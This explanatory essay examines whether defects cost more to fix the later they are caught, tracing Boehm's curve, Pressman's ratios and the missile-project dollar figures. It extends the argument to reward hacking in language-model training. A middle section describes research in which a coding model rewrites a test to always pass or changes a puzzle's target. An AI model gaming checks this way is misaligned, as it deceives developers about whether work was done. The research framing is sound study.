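# The rising cost of fixing defects found late, as an argument for early intervention in engineering and model training

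## What the argument claims

Engineers have long held that the later a mistake in a product is corrected, the more the correction costs. They therefore advise spending money early, on prevention and checks, to avoid expensive repairs near the end. This advice is common in manufacturing and especially in software, where it has shaped how companies write specifications, review designs and schedule tests. The same reasoning can be extended to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them in stages, and an unwanted behavior learned at one stage may persist into the next. Whether the reasoning applies there depends on the exact engineering claim, which people often state loosely.

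### A wrong number in a specification

The software engineer Barry Boehm, whose writings made the claim famous, described a typical case in a foreword, *Be Careful What You Wish For. You May Get It*. He was involved in a project at TRW, an American aerospace and defence contractor, that had rushed its requirements, the document setting out what a system must do. The requirements committed the team to answering every user query within 1 second, a figure based largely on marketing enthusiasm and small demonstrations of off-the-shelf products. The designers later found that those products took 2.5 seconds under the customer's full workload. The best custom system they could devise would cost 100 million dollars, and the customer had 30 million. The customer commissioned prototypes only after this, and they showed that 4 seconds was good enough for 90 percent of the queries and that an off-the-shelf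 product would do within the budget. By then, 18 months had passed and the team had to throw a design away. Boehm points out that writing "1" instead of "4" in a 1000-page specification is enough to turn the cheaper project into the more expensive one.

The mistake entered the work at the requirements stage (the stage introduced), and the team corrected it well into design, before delivery (the stage removed). The delay is the gap between these two stages. Nobody paid the 100 million dollars, which was the price of building to the wrong requirement. The repair cost was the cost of the discarded design and the work to replace it, for which Boehm gives no figure. An early correction would also have cost money, since somebody would still have had to build the prototypes to learn that 4 seconds was enough. The argument concerns the cost-to-fix ratio, which is the cost of fixing a defect at a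 late stage divided by the cost of fixing the same kind of defect at an early one.

### The delayed issue effect

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, gave the belief a name and a form that data could contradict. Their "delayed issue effect" is the claim that issues in a software project are very much more difficult to resolve the longer they remain. Each of the vague words has a definition. "Longer" refers to the gap between the stage at which an issue enters and the stage at which someone resolves it, so the unit is project stages and not days. An issue is "more difficult" if resolving it takes more time or more money, for instance because it needs costly tools or senior staff. "Very much more" sets a threshold: the cost at a given stage must exceed the sum of the costs at all the stages before it. Writing *m*₁ for the cost at the first stage,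 *m*₂ for the cost at the second and so on, the condition at the fifth stage is

*m*₅ > *m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₄

The test for a delayed issue effect is demanding because a repair at each stage must take longer than repairs at all earlier stages combined. Suppose a certain kind of mistake takes 1 hour to fix at the first stage, then 2, 3 and 4 hours at the next three. Repairs keep getting slower, but the sequence fails at the third stage because 3 is not more than 1 + 2. A sequence of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours passes. If the condition holds at every stage, the running total more than doubles each time, so a repair at the fifth stage takes over eight times as long as one at the first. Repair times can therefore rise modestly without a delayed issue effect.

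Other versions are looser. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) says that a fix after delivery is "often 100 times" as expensive as one during requirements and design. The Project Management Institute, a professional body, still teaches a curve. Its *Cost of Change on Software Teams* (2022) says that the average cost of a fix "rises exponentially" with the time it takes to find the defect. The first claim is different because it gives only a ratio between two points, so the cost might stay flat throughout development and jump on the day of release. In that case, a team would have good reason to catch defects before release but little reason to catch them in the first month rather than the sixth.

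People also confuse the effect with weaker claims that sound similar, such as the claim that late defects do more harm. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. Correcting such an error takes a line of arithmetic, and Menzies and colleagues mention the probe as a case of a small error that did enormous damage. Boehm and Basili count lost sales, litigation and wasted working time as operating costs of defects, which they list separately from the cost of fixing them. Such harm can be an excellent reason to act early, but it doesn't show whether the repair itself has become more expensive.

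Another claim is that defects become harder to find. This partly overlaps with the claim that they cost more to fix, because the time a developer spends working out that something is wrong is part of that cost, and Menzies and colleagues count it. But a defect may be more likely to slip through late tests and still be quick to fix once somebody notices it. A fault that every user reports right away may also take months to fix.

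Hardly anyone disputes that prevention is good practice, and that claim doesn't depend on the delayed issue effect. If a team makes 100 mistakes a year and each takes one hour to fix no matter when it is found, better habits that halve the number of mistakes save 50 hours. The delayed issue effect adds the claim that an hour spent early saves many hours later, and large budgets for early work depend on that claim.

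The rising cost of late fixes does not determine which early work a team should do. Boehm and Basili credit it with pushing the industry towards thorough requirements analysis, early verification and prototypes. PMI infers from the same curve that teams should automate their tests and release small changes often, which is a rather different way of running a project. Steve McConnell, a writer on software practice, recommends "phase containment" in *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs*, meaning that a team should detect and correct each defect in the stage that produced it. All of them want to shorten the time between introducing a defect and fixing it, which a team can do by checking more carefully at the start or by reaching the later checks sooner.

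### Training stages and reward hacking

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. Developers usually train a model in stages, together called the training pipeline. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by people or generated by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each stage starts from the numbers set by the previous one, so a habit could pass from one stage to the next.

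The grader seldom measures exactly what the developers want. The score it gives is the proxy reward. The true reward is the score that would show whether the model really did the task, and it is often impractical or impossible to compute. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a household robot. Its owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each at 1 point, but the robot's score counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1, while one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets 0, although the owner would value its work at 2. The proxy therefore ranks the two robots in the wrong order. The paper calls a proxy "hackable" if it ranks at least one pair of behaviours in the opposite order to the true reward. An incomplete score is not always hackable. If the robot's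 score counted the attic and bedroom and left out only the kitchen, no such pair would exist.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. For a coding model, the simplest way is to edit the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small training environment where this is possible. The task is to combine given numbers arithmetically, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with a test that checks the answer. The model is supposed to fill in the blank, but it can also rewrite the test to return "True" for any answer, or change the puzzle's target to one it can easily reach. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves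 the original puzzle, which the experimenters check separately and keep out of the training signal. An attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues stress that this can happen without any hidden plan on the model's part, as long as the score has a loophole.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for a worse outcome. It starts with a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well for some baseline behaviour, and defines reward hacking as occurring when training on that proxy leaves the system with a lower true reward than the baseline had. A model can therefore cheat on some attempts without meeting this definition. Suppose a model solved 50 of 100 puzzles before reinforcement learning, and afterwards solves 70 and cheats on 20. It hacks the reward in a fifth of its attempts,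 but it has improved on its starting point, so *Correlated Proxies* would not class this as reward hacking. For an argument about repair, the count of attempts is the more useful measure, because a developer would want to fix those 20.

### The three premises

Applied to model training, the argument for early intervention has three premises:

1. The cost of repairing a defect rises steeply with the delay between the stage introduced and the stage removed.
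2. Reward hacking in a training pipeline behaves like such a defect: it enters at one stage, survives into later ones, and becomes more expensive to remove as training goes on.
3. Early prevention costs less than the late cost it is expected to avoid.

Therefore developers should intervene early, before the model has learned to hack the reward.

Early prevention here means steps such as filtering the example answers or repairing the grader. Late correction means acting after the model has learned the exploit, such as by training it further against the exploit.

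Premise 1 is a generalisation from engineering, and it supports the conclusion only by analogy. If it were false of software, reward hacking might still get harder to remove with every stage of training, and experiments on models could show this. But there would no longer be grounds to presume that late repair costs more because it always does. Even if premise 1 is true of software, that alone is little evidence about models, because premise 2 is still needed to connect the two.

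Premise 1 would be false if repair costs were flat across stages, if they rose too gently to justify much spending at the start, or if something other than delay made late repairs expensive. For example, the defects that survive until late may be the difficult ones, which would have been just as expensive to fix in the first week, so the cost-to-fix ratio has to compare defects of the same kind. Costs may also rise steeply in some projects and not in others, in which case anyone applying the premise to model training has to show that training resembles the projects with steep increases.

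Premise 2 could fail in other ways. Reward hacking might first arise during reinforcement learning, from the pressure to score well, leaving nothing to catch at an earlier stage. Khalifa and colleagues raise this as an open question about earlier work, asking whether the behaviour comes purely from reinforcement learning or whether fine-tuning introduces it beforehand. Reward hacking might also fade when later training rewards other things. Or it might persist, and even become more frequent, while remaining as easy to remove at the end as at the beginning. An increase in how often a model cheats is easily mistaken for an increase in how hard the cheating is to fix. A model that cheats on nine tasks in ten is worse than one that cheats on one in ten, but if the same short round of further training cures both, delay has not made the repair harder.

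Premise 3 depends on probabilities as well as costs. Prevention costs money on every training run, including those in which nothing would have gone wrong. To pay for itself, it must cost less than the late cost multiplied by the chance that the model would otherwise learn to cheat and by the share of those cases that it prevents. If the late cost is 100 units, one run in ten would go wrong, and a filter stops half of those cases, the filter is worth at most 5 units. The premise is false for any filter that costs more. The cost of filtering depends on what the developers must be able to check. Khalifa and colleagues compare removing bad examples before fine-tuning with penalising cheating during reinforcement learning. Filtering requires a reliable check of whether each example really solves its task, but the check runs only once, on a fixed set of data. The penalty can work with a simpler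 detector of file tampering, but the detector has to run throughout training.

The late cost may also include the harm that a cheating model does before anyone corrects it. If that harm is large, premise 3 can hold even if repair costs do not rise with delay. Early intervention would then be justified by the weaker claim that late defects do more damage, not by the delayed issue effect.

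## Why a late repair should cost more

Premise 1 needs a reason why a repair should get more expensive from one stage to the next. The clearest reasons come from manufacturing, where a late repair can waste material and labour already put into the product. Each reason depends on a condition that only some products meet.

### Scrapping a faulty part or swapping it

Suppose a faulty 2-dollar part goes into a 20-dollar assembly, which goes into a 200-dollar product. If a worker notices the fault before assembly and throws the part away, the factory loses 2 dollars. If the factory has to scrap the assembly, it loses 20 dollars, and if it has to scrap the finished product, it loses 200. The loss goes up tenfold at each stage only because the factory has attached more value to the bad part. The delay itself adds nothing to the loss. An assembly that sits in a warehouse for a year before anyone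 finds the fault still costs 20 dollars to scrap. If the assembly were worth 3 dollars and the product 4, the same two stages would only double the loss.

The condition is that the factory can't get the part back out. If a technician can swap it with 5 dollars of labour, the tenfold steps disappear:

| Where the worker finds the fault | Loss if the factory scraps the whole item | Cost if a technician swaps the part |
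|---|---|---|
| Loose part | 2 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Assembly | 20 dollars | 7 dollars |
| Finished product | 200 dollars | 7 dollars |

Real swaps can cost far more than 5 dollars. In a textbook example on EDACafe, a site for electronics designers, a company buys 100,000 chips at 10 dollars each and solders one onto each computer motherboard. A board that fails because of a bad chip costs 200 dollars on average to repair, 20 times the price of the chip. If 5 percent of the chips are bad, repairs cost 1 million dollars, as much as the company paid for all the chips. This cost comes from repair work rather than scrapped boards, and it would fall if chips were easier to replace.

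### Later work that depends on the mistake

Engineers also build other things, such as neighbouring parts and the tools to make them, around a mistaken decision. GoEngineer's *The Hidden Cost of Late Engineering Changes* puts the cost of a late 15-millimetre change to a vehicle at 5 million dollars. The change affected the doors, roof, glass and pillars. Engineers had to repeat studies of what the driver could see, and expensive prototypes became useless.

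Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Managing the process of engineering change orders*, studied how a car maker handled changes to a vehicle's climate control system. Jarratt, Clarkson and Eckert, in *Engineering change*, cite two changes to a single car component from this research. One affected the production tooling and cost about 190,000 dollars. The other cost less than 10,000 dollars because the company made it before it had any tooling. These were different changes, so the gap of 19 times or more doesn't measure how much more the same fix costs when made late, but it does show that the extra money went into tooling.

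The cost of fixing a defect may rise in a jump. According to Quality Magazine, a trade journal, a change during concept work or digital design may take hours or days of engineering time, but the cost rises sharply once a company has cut tooling, ordered parts or assembled components.

Other dependencies build up gradually. Jarratt and colleagues cite research on helicopter design in which engineers typically gave many components a 25 percent safety margin and used it up as the design came together. Suppose a bracket can hold 125 kilograms and has to carry 100. Early on, the team can add 10 kilograms of equipment without changing the bracket. Later, after other additions have brought the load to 120, the same 10 kilograms requires a new bracket, and perhaps a stronger frame to hold it. As the margins run out, a small change becomes more likely to set off a string of others.

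This mechanism applies only when other work depends on the mistake. If engineers can correct a component without changing how it connects to other components, the repair stays local no matter how late they make it.

### Tracing a symptom to its source

A late test often shows that something is wrong without showing what. Gamma Electronics' *Automatic Testing* (1987) describes two ways to test a circuit board. An in-circuit tester presses probes against the board's connections and checks the components individually, so a failed check points to a particular component. A functional tester feeds signals into the whole board and compares the output with the expected one. If the output is wrong, an operator has to probe backwards through the circuit, point by point, to find the faulty component.

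The search for a defect can also fail. Ungar's *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events* discusses cases where a test of a complete system indicates a failure but the repair staff find nothing wrong. The company pays for the attempted repair, the customer is unhappy, and nobody knows whether the equipment is sound.

A defect costs more to trace later if later tests reveal only symptoms and the product by then contains more parts that could have caused them. Good diagnostic tools reduce this effect. Earlier tests can't detect some faults, so those faults have no cheap early repair to compare with the late one. In 1987, for example, in-circuit testers generally ran digital tests at 1 megahertz, while some functional testers reached 30. A board with a timing fault that showed up only near its normal speed would pass the in-circuit test and then fail the functional test.

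Researchers also have trouble tracing errors to their origin. Jarratt and colleagues cite a study of three aerospace companies that found it difficult, if not impossible, to say when an error had entered the design. To measure the delay before a repair, researchers need to know the stage at which the error was introduced, and company records may not show it.

### Copies already shipped

A wrong drawing needs only one correction before production, but once a factory has shipped 50,000 products made from it, the company may have to reach their owners and repair every one. For many physical goods, this is probably the largest jump in repair cost. It applies if each copy needs its own repair and the company chooses to make those repairs, which it may not do for a minor fault.

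Within this period the total cost grows linearly with time, not exponentially. If a factory ships 1,000 faulty units a month and each costs 50 dollars to repair, the bill grows by 50,000 dollars every month. The repair cost per unit stays the same, so a company that makes a single copy of something, such as a bridge, doesn't face this increase.

### Repeated testing and approval

Once a company has released a design to its suppliers and factories, engineers usually have to go through a procedure to correct it. In the common procedure that Jarratt and colleagues describe, somebody files a request, engineers look for solutions and assess the effect on schedules and suppliers, and a board of managers from several departments decides whether to go ahead. Staff then have to update the documents and make sure that the factory isn't working from old ones. A change may also invalidate tests that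 the product has already passed, as happened with the driver vision studies.

Machowski and Dale (1995), in *The application of quality costing to engineering changes*, found that administration alone cost a telecommunications equipment maker an average of 1,000 pounds per change. If that average held for small changes, correcting one wrong dimension on a drawing would cost over 1,000 pounds, even if the engineering took only a few minutes. Terwiesch and Loch found that changes could take weeks or months to process, and in extreme cases over a year. The causes they identified included complicated approvals, queues for scarce staff and changes that set off further changes. In an earlier working paper on the same case, they wrote that the administrative process "fundamentally determines" what a change costs.

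Some of the cost of a late repair comes from how a company has chosen to organise itself. Jarratt and colleagues quote a comparison of car makers from around 1990, in which Japanese projects had almost as many changes as Western ones but made them earlier and with less bureaucracy. This has limits, because the maker of a product that can kill people has good reason to repeat the tests after even a small change.

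### The rule of ten and the 1-10-100 rule

These mechanisms don't explain why costs would multiply by ten in particular, but engineers have quoted that number for decades. Under the "rule of ten", the cost of a change rises on average by a factor of 10 from one design phase to the next, so a change during manufacture would cost 1,000 times as much as the same change during detailed design. Jarratt and colleagues credit the rule to Clark and Fujimoto's 1991 study of the car industry and to a 1997 work by Anderson.

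Electronics has its own version, which concerns tests instead of design phases. *Testing Methods*, a chapter in the handbook *Test and Measurement: Know It All*, cites an industry aphorism that finding a fault at any stage of manufacturing costs 10 times what it would have cost at the stage before. The chapter adds that a study by Agilent Technologies put the multiplier closer to 6. Agilent sold test equipment, so it had no obvious motive to understate the figure. Over three stages, a factor of 6 multiplies the cost by 216, while a factor of 10 multiplies it by 1,000. The chapter also notes that 10 may be too low for faults that reach customers.

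Electronic Design's *It Doesn't Take a Geologist To Find a Fault in a PCB* (2000) repeats the tenfold rule for circuit boards but warns against relying on it. An early test saves money only if it catches enough additional faults to pay for itself and its probes can reach the connections on the board, which isn't possible on many dense modern boards. Another Electronic Design article gives a third version, in which the cost rises tenfold once, when a design goes into manufacturing, and calls it a "rough rule of thumb". The tenfold increase measures something different in each of the three versions, so evidence for one would not support the others.

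People also put the rule into calculations whose results then look like evidence for it. Circuits Assembly, a trade magazine, estimates the cost of defects on a production line by assuming that the first repair station misses a tenth of them and that these cost 10 times as much at each later stage. CoLab's *Rework is no longer a necessary evil* puts the cost of recalling a faulty General Motors ignition switch at 4.1 billion dollars, then divides by 100,000 to conclude that an early fix would have cost 41,000 dollars. That figure comes from the cost curve the example is supposed to illustrate, not from an observed cost.

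The "1-10-100" rule is similar and has an even less certain history. AKF Partners' *1-10-100 rule in quality software development* traces it to George Labovitz and Yu Sang Chang, who introduced it in 1992 for data quality. In the consultancy's software version, a bug costs 1 dollar if the programmer catches it while coding, 10 dollars if testers catch it, and 100 or more if it affects customers. The 1 dollar stands for "little to nothing", so it isn't a measurement, and the last figure seems to mix the price of the repair with harm to the customer. De Baar, in *Is the 1:10:100 Rule still valid?*, gives the steps as requirements, construction and production, and someone replying on the same forum thought the numbers came from IBM.

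The earliest sources found date from 1991 for the rule of ten and 1992 for the 1-10-100 rule, though older ones may exist. Few measurements accompany these rules. Agilent's multiplier was about 6, and the two tooling costs differ by a factor of at least 19. These figures make it plausible that a late change in a factory often costs several times as much as an early one, but they don't support a fixed multiplier that could be applied to other industries.

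### Prevention, appraisal and failure costs

Quality engineers account for defects without a fixed multiplier by sorting the costs of quality into four groups. Prevention covers training, better procedures and devices such as a fixture that a part fits only the right way round. Appraisal is the cost of inspecting and testing. Internal failure is the cost of scrap and rework inside the factory, and external failure is what the company pays after a bad product reaches a customer, for example under warranty.

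Failure costs can be a large part of the total. Quality Digest, another trade magazine, gives the example of a company with 250 million dollars in sales whose repairs, rework, scrap, warranty claims and write-offs added up to 20 percent of sales, or about 200,000 dollars per working day. The magazine recommends prevention over more inspection, because an inspector finds a defect only after the company has paid to make the defective product, and inspection doesn't recover that money.

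Earlier inspection has a price as well, since somebody has to test the good parts to find the bad ones. The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out when this is worthwhile for bare circuit boards, and I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, reproduces his equations. Let *p* be the share of boards that are faulty, *k*₁ the cost of testing one bare board, and *k*₂ the cost of testing and repairing a board after workers have loaded it with components. The total cost is lowest if the company tests every bare board when

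*k*₁ < *p* × *k*₂

and tests none of them when *k*₁ is larger than *p* × *k*₂. The same comparison works for the 10-dollar chip, whose failure leads to a 200-dollar board repair. If 5 percent of chips are bad, a test that catches all of them is worth up to 10 dollars per chip. If only 0.1 percent are bad, it is worth up to 20 cents. The late repair costs 200 dollars in both cases, but the company has to test about 20 chips to find a bad one in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

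Dick (1993), in *Cost Modelling and Concurrent Engineering for Testable Design*, treats tests of components and boards as optional additions to the final test of the whole system. He proposes choosing among them with a cost model that covers the product's whole life. He points out that not testing at all could be the cheapest plan if a company could make its products perfectly.

Machowski and Dale applied this kind of accounting to the telecommunications company and estimated that failures connected with its change procedure cost between 168,000 and 210,000 pounds a year. In response, the company introduced preventive measures, including an awareness programme for engineers and a method in which they list the possible failures of a design before anyone builds it. Managers can learn from such an estimate how much failure costs them, but not whether an additional pound spent on prevention would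 save more than a pound. To find that out, a company would have to increase its prevention spending and measure how far failure costs fell, preferably in comparison with a similar factory that had changed nothing.

The accounts also don't record how long a defect went unnoticed. A scrapped 200-dollar product counts as internal failure whether the fault was an hour or a year old, so a company with high failure costs may have many defects, defects found late, or both.

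### The software version

Software has no material to scrap, and the nearest equivalent is the labour wasted when a team deletes code. The argument for rising costs therefore rests mostly on later work that depends on the mistake. McConnell notes that one changed requirement can require changes in code, tests and manuals. Think Insights' *Boehm's Law* adds training material and operating procedures. It also mentions memory, since the person who fixes a defect months later may not be the one who introduced it.

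How much code a late repair has to change depends on how the team wrote the program. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong rate of tax. If programmers typed the rate into 40 different places as the program grew, somebody has to find and correct all 40, which is harder than correcting the 3 that existed earlier. If they put the rate in one module and had the rest of the program look it up there, the correction takes a single edit, whether in the first month or the fortieth. Modular design keeps a late repair as small as an early one only as long as the connections between modules stay the same. If the shop discovers that it needs a different rate for each customer's country, the module may require an address that the other parts of the program never supplied.

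Automated tests reduce the cost of checking a repair, because a computer can rerun thousands of checks in minutes that might have taken people weeks. They also help programmers trace a defect. If a test passed in the morning and fails after lunch, the cause is probably something they changed in between. These benefits are limited to behaviour that somebody has written a test for.

Quick release shortens the delay and makes shipped copies easier to correct. If the program runs on the company's own servers, replacing it there corrects it for every user. Repairing a program inside a pacemaker or a car is more like repairing a manufactured product, since the company may have to reach each device and repeat a formal approval.

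Mountain Goat Software's *The Cost of Change Curve Is Outdated* argues that these practices have flattened the steep curve that Boehm made famous. It claims that a late change to a requirement used to take weeks, because developers had to alter the screens, the underlying logic, the database and the test scripts, but now often takes hours or days with modular code, good tests and AI coding tools. The company trains people in agile methods, which rely on cheap change, and its article gives no measurements. Its reasoning still follows from the mechanisms, because if dependence, tracing and repeated testing make late repairs expensive, reducing them should lower the cost.

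### Beck's case for deciding late

In Extreme Programming (XP), a team releases small pieces of working software often and designs only for the needs it has now. Kent Beck based the method on the possibility that the cost of a change rises only slowly over a project, in which case a team should make its decisions as late as it can. In passages from his 1999 book quoted in O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*, Beck calls this flat curve "the technical premise for XP" and accepts that "a steep change cost curve makes XP impossible".

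Waiting can help because a team knows more later on. Suppose a feature takes 10 days to build today, and there is a 40 percent chance that customers will turn out not to want it. If adding it next year would take 12 days, waiting takes 7.2 days of work on average (60 percent of 12), so the team should wait. If adding it next year would take 100 days, waiting takes 60 days on average, so the team should build it now. The two choices take the same work on average if adding the feature next year would take about 17 days. Beck's advice can therefore work if the curve rises a little, but not if it rises anywhere near tenfold.

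Beck's argument is conditional and doesn't show that costs are flat in any actual project. It also concerns decisions a team can put off. A known defect is different because it may be doing harm every day, and there is usually no benefit in waiting to repair it, even if the repair will cost the same next year.

Hardware engineers have made similar arguments. Jarratt and colleagues report a proposal by Fricke and others to "break" the rule of ten by designing products that are easy to change, since a company that settles every decision early may lose to competitors who respond to their customers. Machine Design's *dealing with change in design projects* describes a team that wasted 70,000 dollars on the wrong design for a bicycle hub, when 5,000 dollars of prototypes would have kept its options open. Prototyping is also early spending, but it gives the team information without committing it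 to a design.

Leaving changes until after release can be right even when they then cost ten times more. The Electronic Design article that describes the tenfold jump at manufacturing gives an example in which each month of delay costs a company $500,000 in profit and releasing the design early saves a month. Changes that would have cost $20,000 before release cost $200,000 afterward, but the company still comes out $320,000 ahead after paying the extra $180,000. Releasing early would lose money only if the changes would have cost more than about $55,000 before release.

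## The original software figures and where they came from

Beck's advice to decide late and the opposite advice to settle requirements early both depend on how steeply repair costs rise in software. Most of the figures people quote for this increase trace back to a chart that Barry Boehm published in 1976 and extended in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*.

### Boehm's curve

The chart's horizontal axis lists the stages of a project in order. The version reprinted in Boehm's *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983) has six: requirements, design, code, development test, acceptance test and operation. Each point sits at the stage in which a team detected and corrected an error. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) describes the vertical axis as the cost of fixing a defect in one stage relative to the cost of fixing the same defect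 in another, so the axis has no currency units.

The cost of fixing a defect rises about 100-fold on the line for large projects, and Menzies and colleagues point out that this rise happens before delivery. If the curve is right, a team has reason to catch mistakes early in development, not just before release.

The data came from four American organisations: TRW, where Boehm worked; IBM; the telephone company GTE; and Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Boehm later added a flatter line for smaller projects, which he dates to 1980. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, he and Basili put the ratio for small, noncritical systems closer to 5:1 than 100:1. They added that good architecture can greatly reduce the cost increase even in large critical systems, because it confines most repairs to small modules. Their example was a million-line system. According to Menzies and colleagues, design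 changes in that system took only about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing.

Boehm's own claim is therefore more qualified than the version most people learned, and the figures attributed to him range from 5-fold to 200-fold. Menzies and colleagues reproduce another chart from the 1981 book, in which the cost rises 40-fold between requirements and acceptance testing. In 1988, Boehm and Philip Papaccio wrote that requirements defects could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once they reached users. McConnell, in *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001), called this the highest published ratio he had seen and "a rough average".

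Boehm combined the curve with the observation that most errors on large projects are made before coding starts. The steep rise in cost would matter little if few errors started early. He classified the errors from a military command system at TRW and found that those involving tape drives, hardware and the user interface came mostly from design, while errors in computation came mostly from coding.

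### What the chart leaves open

Menzies and colleagues report that the data points behind the curve are not published, so readers can't check the curve against them or tell how many repairs each point represents and how much those repairs varied. The 1983 version is labelled "median – TRW survey", but Boehm doesn't describe the survey there.

The unit of cost is also unclear. Menzies and colleagues could not tell from the TRW and GTE papers whether cost meant working time or everything a company paid, including materials and travel. Suppose a programmer paid 50 dollars an hour takes two hours to correct a line of code. If she makes the same correction at a customer's site and the trip costs 900 dollars, the repair still takes two hours but costs ten times as much.

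Boehm's 1983 caption refers to the cost "to fix or change software", so the curve may include changes that aren't repairs. Customers may ask for larger changes when they see a nearly finished product than when they see a plan. The curve would then rise even if no defect had become harder to fix.

The most serious gap is that the chart doesn't measure delay. Its horizontal axis shows only the stage when a defect was removed, but the delay also depends on the stage when it was introduced. Suppose that a requirements mistake always takes 20 hours to fix and a typing slip always takes 1 hour, no matter when someone finds them. If early reviews turn up 90 slips and 10 requirements mistakes, the average repair takes 2.9 hours. If users later report 10 slips and 90 requirements mistakes, the average is 18.1 hours. The chart would show a sixfold rise even though delay had not made any repair slower.

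Tracing the four sources doesn't settle these questions. For the IBM data, Boehm cites a 1974 report by Michael Fagan on inspecting designs and code. In *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*, the programmer Graham Lee describes a paper on the same subject. He found a factor of 10 to 100 only in an anecdote about working without inspections, while the study itself measured how much time inspections saved. Boehm reports Fagan's results as a net saving of 23 percent of programmers' time during coding and 38 percent fewer errors in operation. Those results are respectable evidence that an early check can save more time than it takes, whatever the ratio between late and early repair costs.

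### Pressman's ratios

Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach* (1982) made a different set of numbers famous, in which an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman described them as "based on actual cost data collected for large software projects". He cited 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, titled "Implementing Software Inspections".

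The software developer Laurent Bossavit concludes in his *Rubric* note on the Pressman ratios that the institute was a corporate training programme in Los Angeles, not a research body. A staff member described it as an IBM educational unit that offered advanced courses. It was operating by 1967 and had changed its name before 1982. If the course drew on real projects, the data can't be more recent than 1981 and could be as old as the institute.

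Pressman's last figure, for repairs after release, also changed between editions. Bossavit discusses the textbook in *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (2016), posted under the name Morendil. A reader who had the first edition replied that it gave 67 units, not 60 to 100. Neither man knew why it changed.

Bossavit is mild about Pressman, who did name his source, but much harsher on later writers. Some of them dropped the textbook from the citation and credited the institute directly, which made course notes look like an IBM study. A 2008 article credited the institute with finding that an error found after release costs up to 100 times more than one found during maintenance. This makes no sense, because maintenance happens after release. A 2014 conference paper credited a ratio of 200 to 1 to researchers at the institute in 2009, nearly three decades after the institute had given up that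 name. Its actual source was an IBM white paper, which had taken the data from Boehm and Papaccio.

### The dollar figures from a missile project

Another series is in dollars, which makes it look more like a measurement. It puts the average cost of fixing a defect at $139 during requirements, $455 during design, $977 during coding, $7,136 during testing and $14,102 during maintenance, a ratio of about 1:3:7:50:100. Writers often credit these numbers to Boehm and Basili's *Top 10 List*, which doesn't contain them.

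In a *Rubric* note, Bossavit traces the Wolverton ratios to a 1970s conference tutorial that used data from Safeguard, an American anti-missile programme. He first named the ratios after R. W. Wolverton, whom a later report cited for them, and then found that the tutorial's chart credited the error costs to R. O. Lewis.

That later report argued for paying an independent team to check software. It gave 195, 489, 977 and 7,136 dollars for the four stages before maintenance and extrapolated a fifth figure of 14,655. The version with 139, 455 and 14,102 seems to have started with a case study by Cigital, a software consultancy. Only 977 and 7,136 appear in both versions. The report's other figures are suspiciously neat, since 195 is about a fifth of 977, 489 is about half of 977, and 14,655 is exactly 15 times 977. Somebody may have calculated them from round ratios instead of recording them.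 Bossavit suspects that Cigital then adjusted the numbers to hide those ratios, and he says the company made up the 14,102.

He also objects that Lewis's data combined all changes, so it couldn't show what defects alone cost. Other writers still came to treat $977 as an industry average for fixing an error during coding. Pressman replaced his earlier ratios with this figure in his seventh edition in 2010. Bossavit estimates that inflation alone would have raised the amount to about $3,265 by then.

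Some of the data points on Boehm's chart in the 1981 book are also labeled "Safeguard", so anyone who cites both the curve and the dollar figures may be counting the same missile project twice.

### A chart with different axes

Many authors cite a 1999 conference presentation by Robert Grady, who studied defects at Hewlett-Packard, next to a bar chart of what it costs to correct a requirements defect discovered during requirements, design, coding, testing or operation. *Diseased disciplines* describes how Bossavit obtained the original presentation and found a different chart. Grady had compared defects that were all discovered after release. His bars showed how much more each cost to fix then than shortly after its creation, depending on whether it came from specifications, design, code or testing.

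The copied chart fixes the stage at which a defect is introduced and varies the stage at which it is removed, while Grady's did the reverse. Both charts fit the idea that a longer delay costs more, since a specification defect found after release has survived longest. But Grady's chart has only one bar for specification defects, which compares a very late repair with a very early one. It doesn't show the cost of fixing the same defect during design, coding or testing, which a manager would need to know to decide where to add a check.

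In a 1989 article, apparently about the same study, Grady wrote that the study "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects". He used averages from several other studies instead. The 1999 chart may therefore contain no repair times measured at Hewlett-Packard.

### Confirmation from the same data

Graham Lee looked into the figures because he had reprinted a table from McConnell's *Code Complete* in his own book on testing iPhone software. In the table, an architecture defect that costs $1,000 to fix immediately costs $15,000 to fix during system test. McConnell introduced the table as "hard data" and listed his references beneath it, but Lee tried to rebuild the table from them and could not.

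In one reference, a web article, Dean Leffingwell wrote that later studies had confirmed the work at GTE, TRW and IBM. He cited Boehm and Papaccio's 1988 paper as confirmation, but Lee found that its numbers came from the same GTE, TRW and IBM studies. Another reference discussed the cost of all kinds of changes, and a third was Grady's presentation. Lee could not obtain one of the books, so he couldn't rule out that it contained the missing data. He withdrew the table and apologised to his readers.

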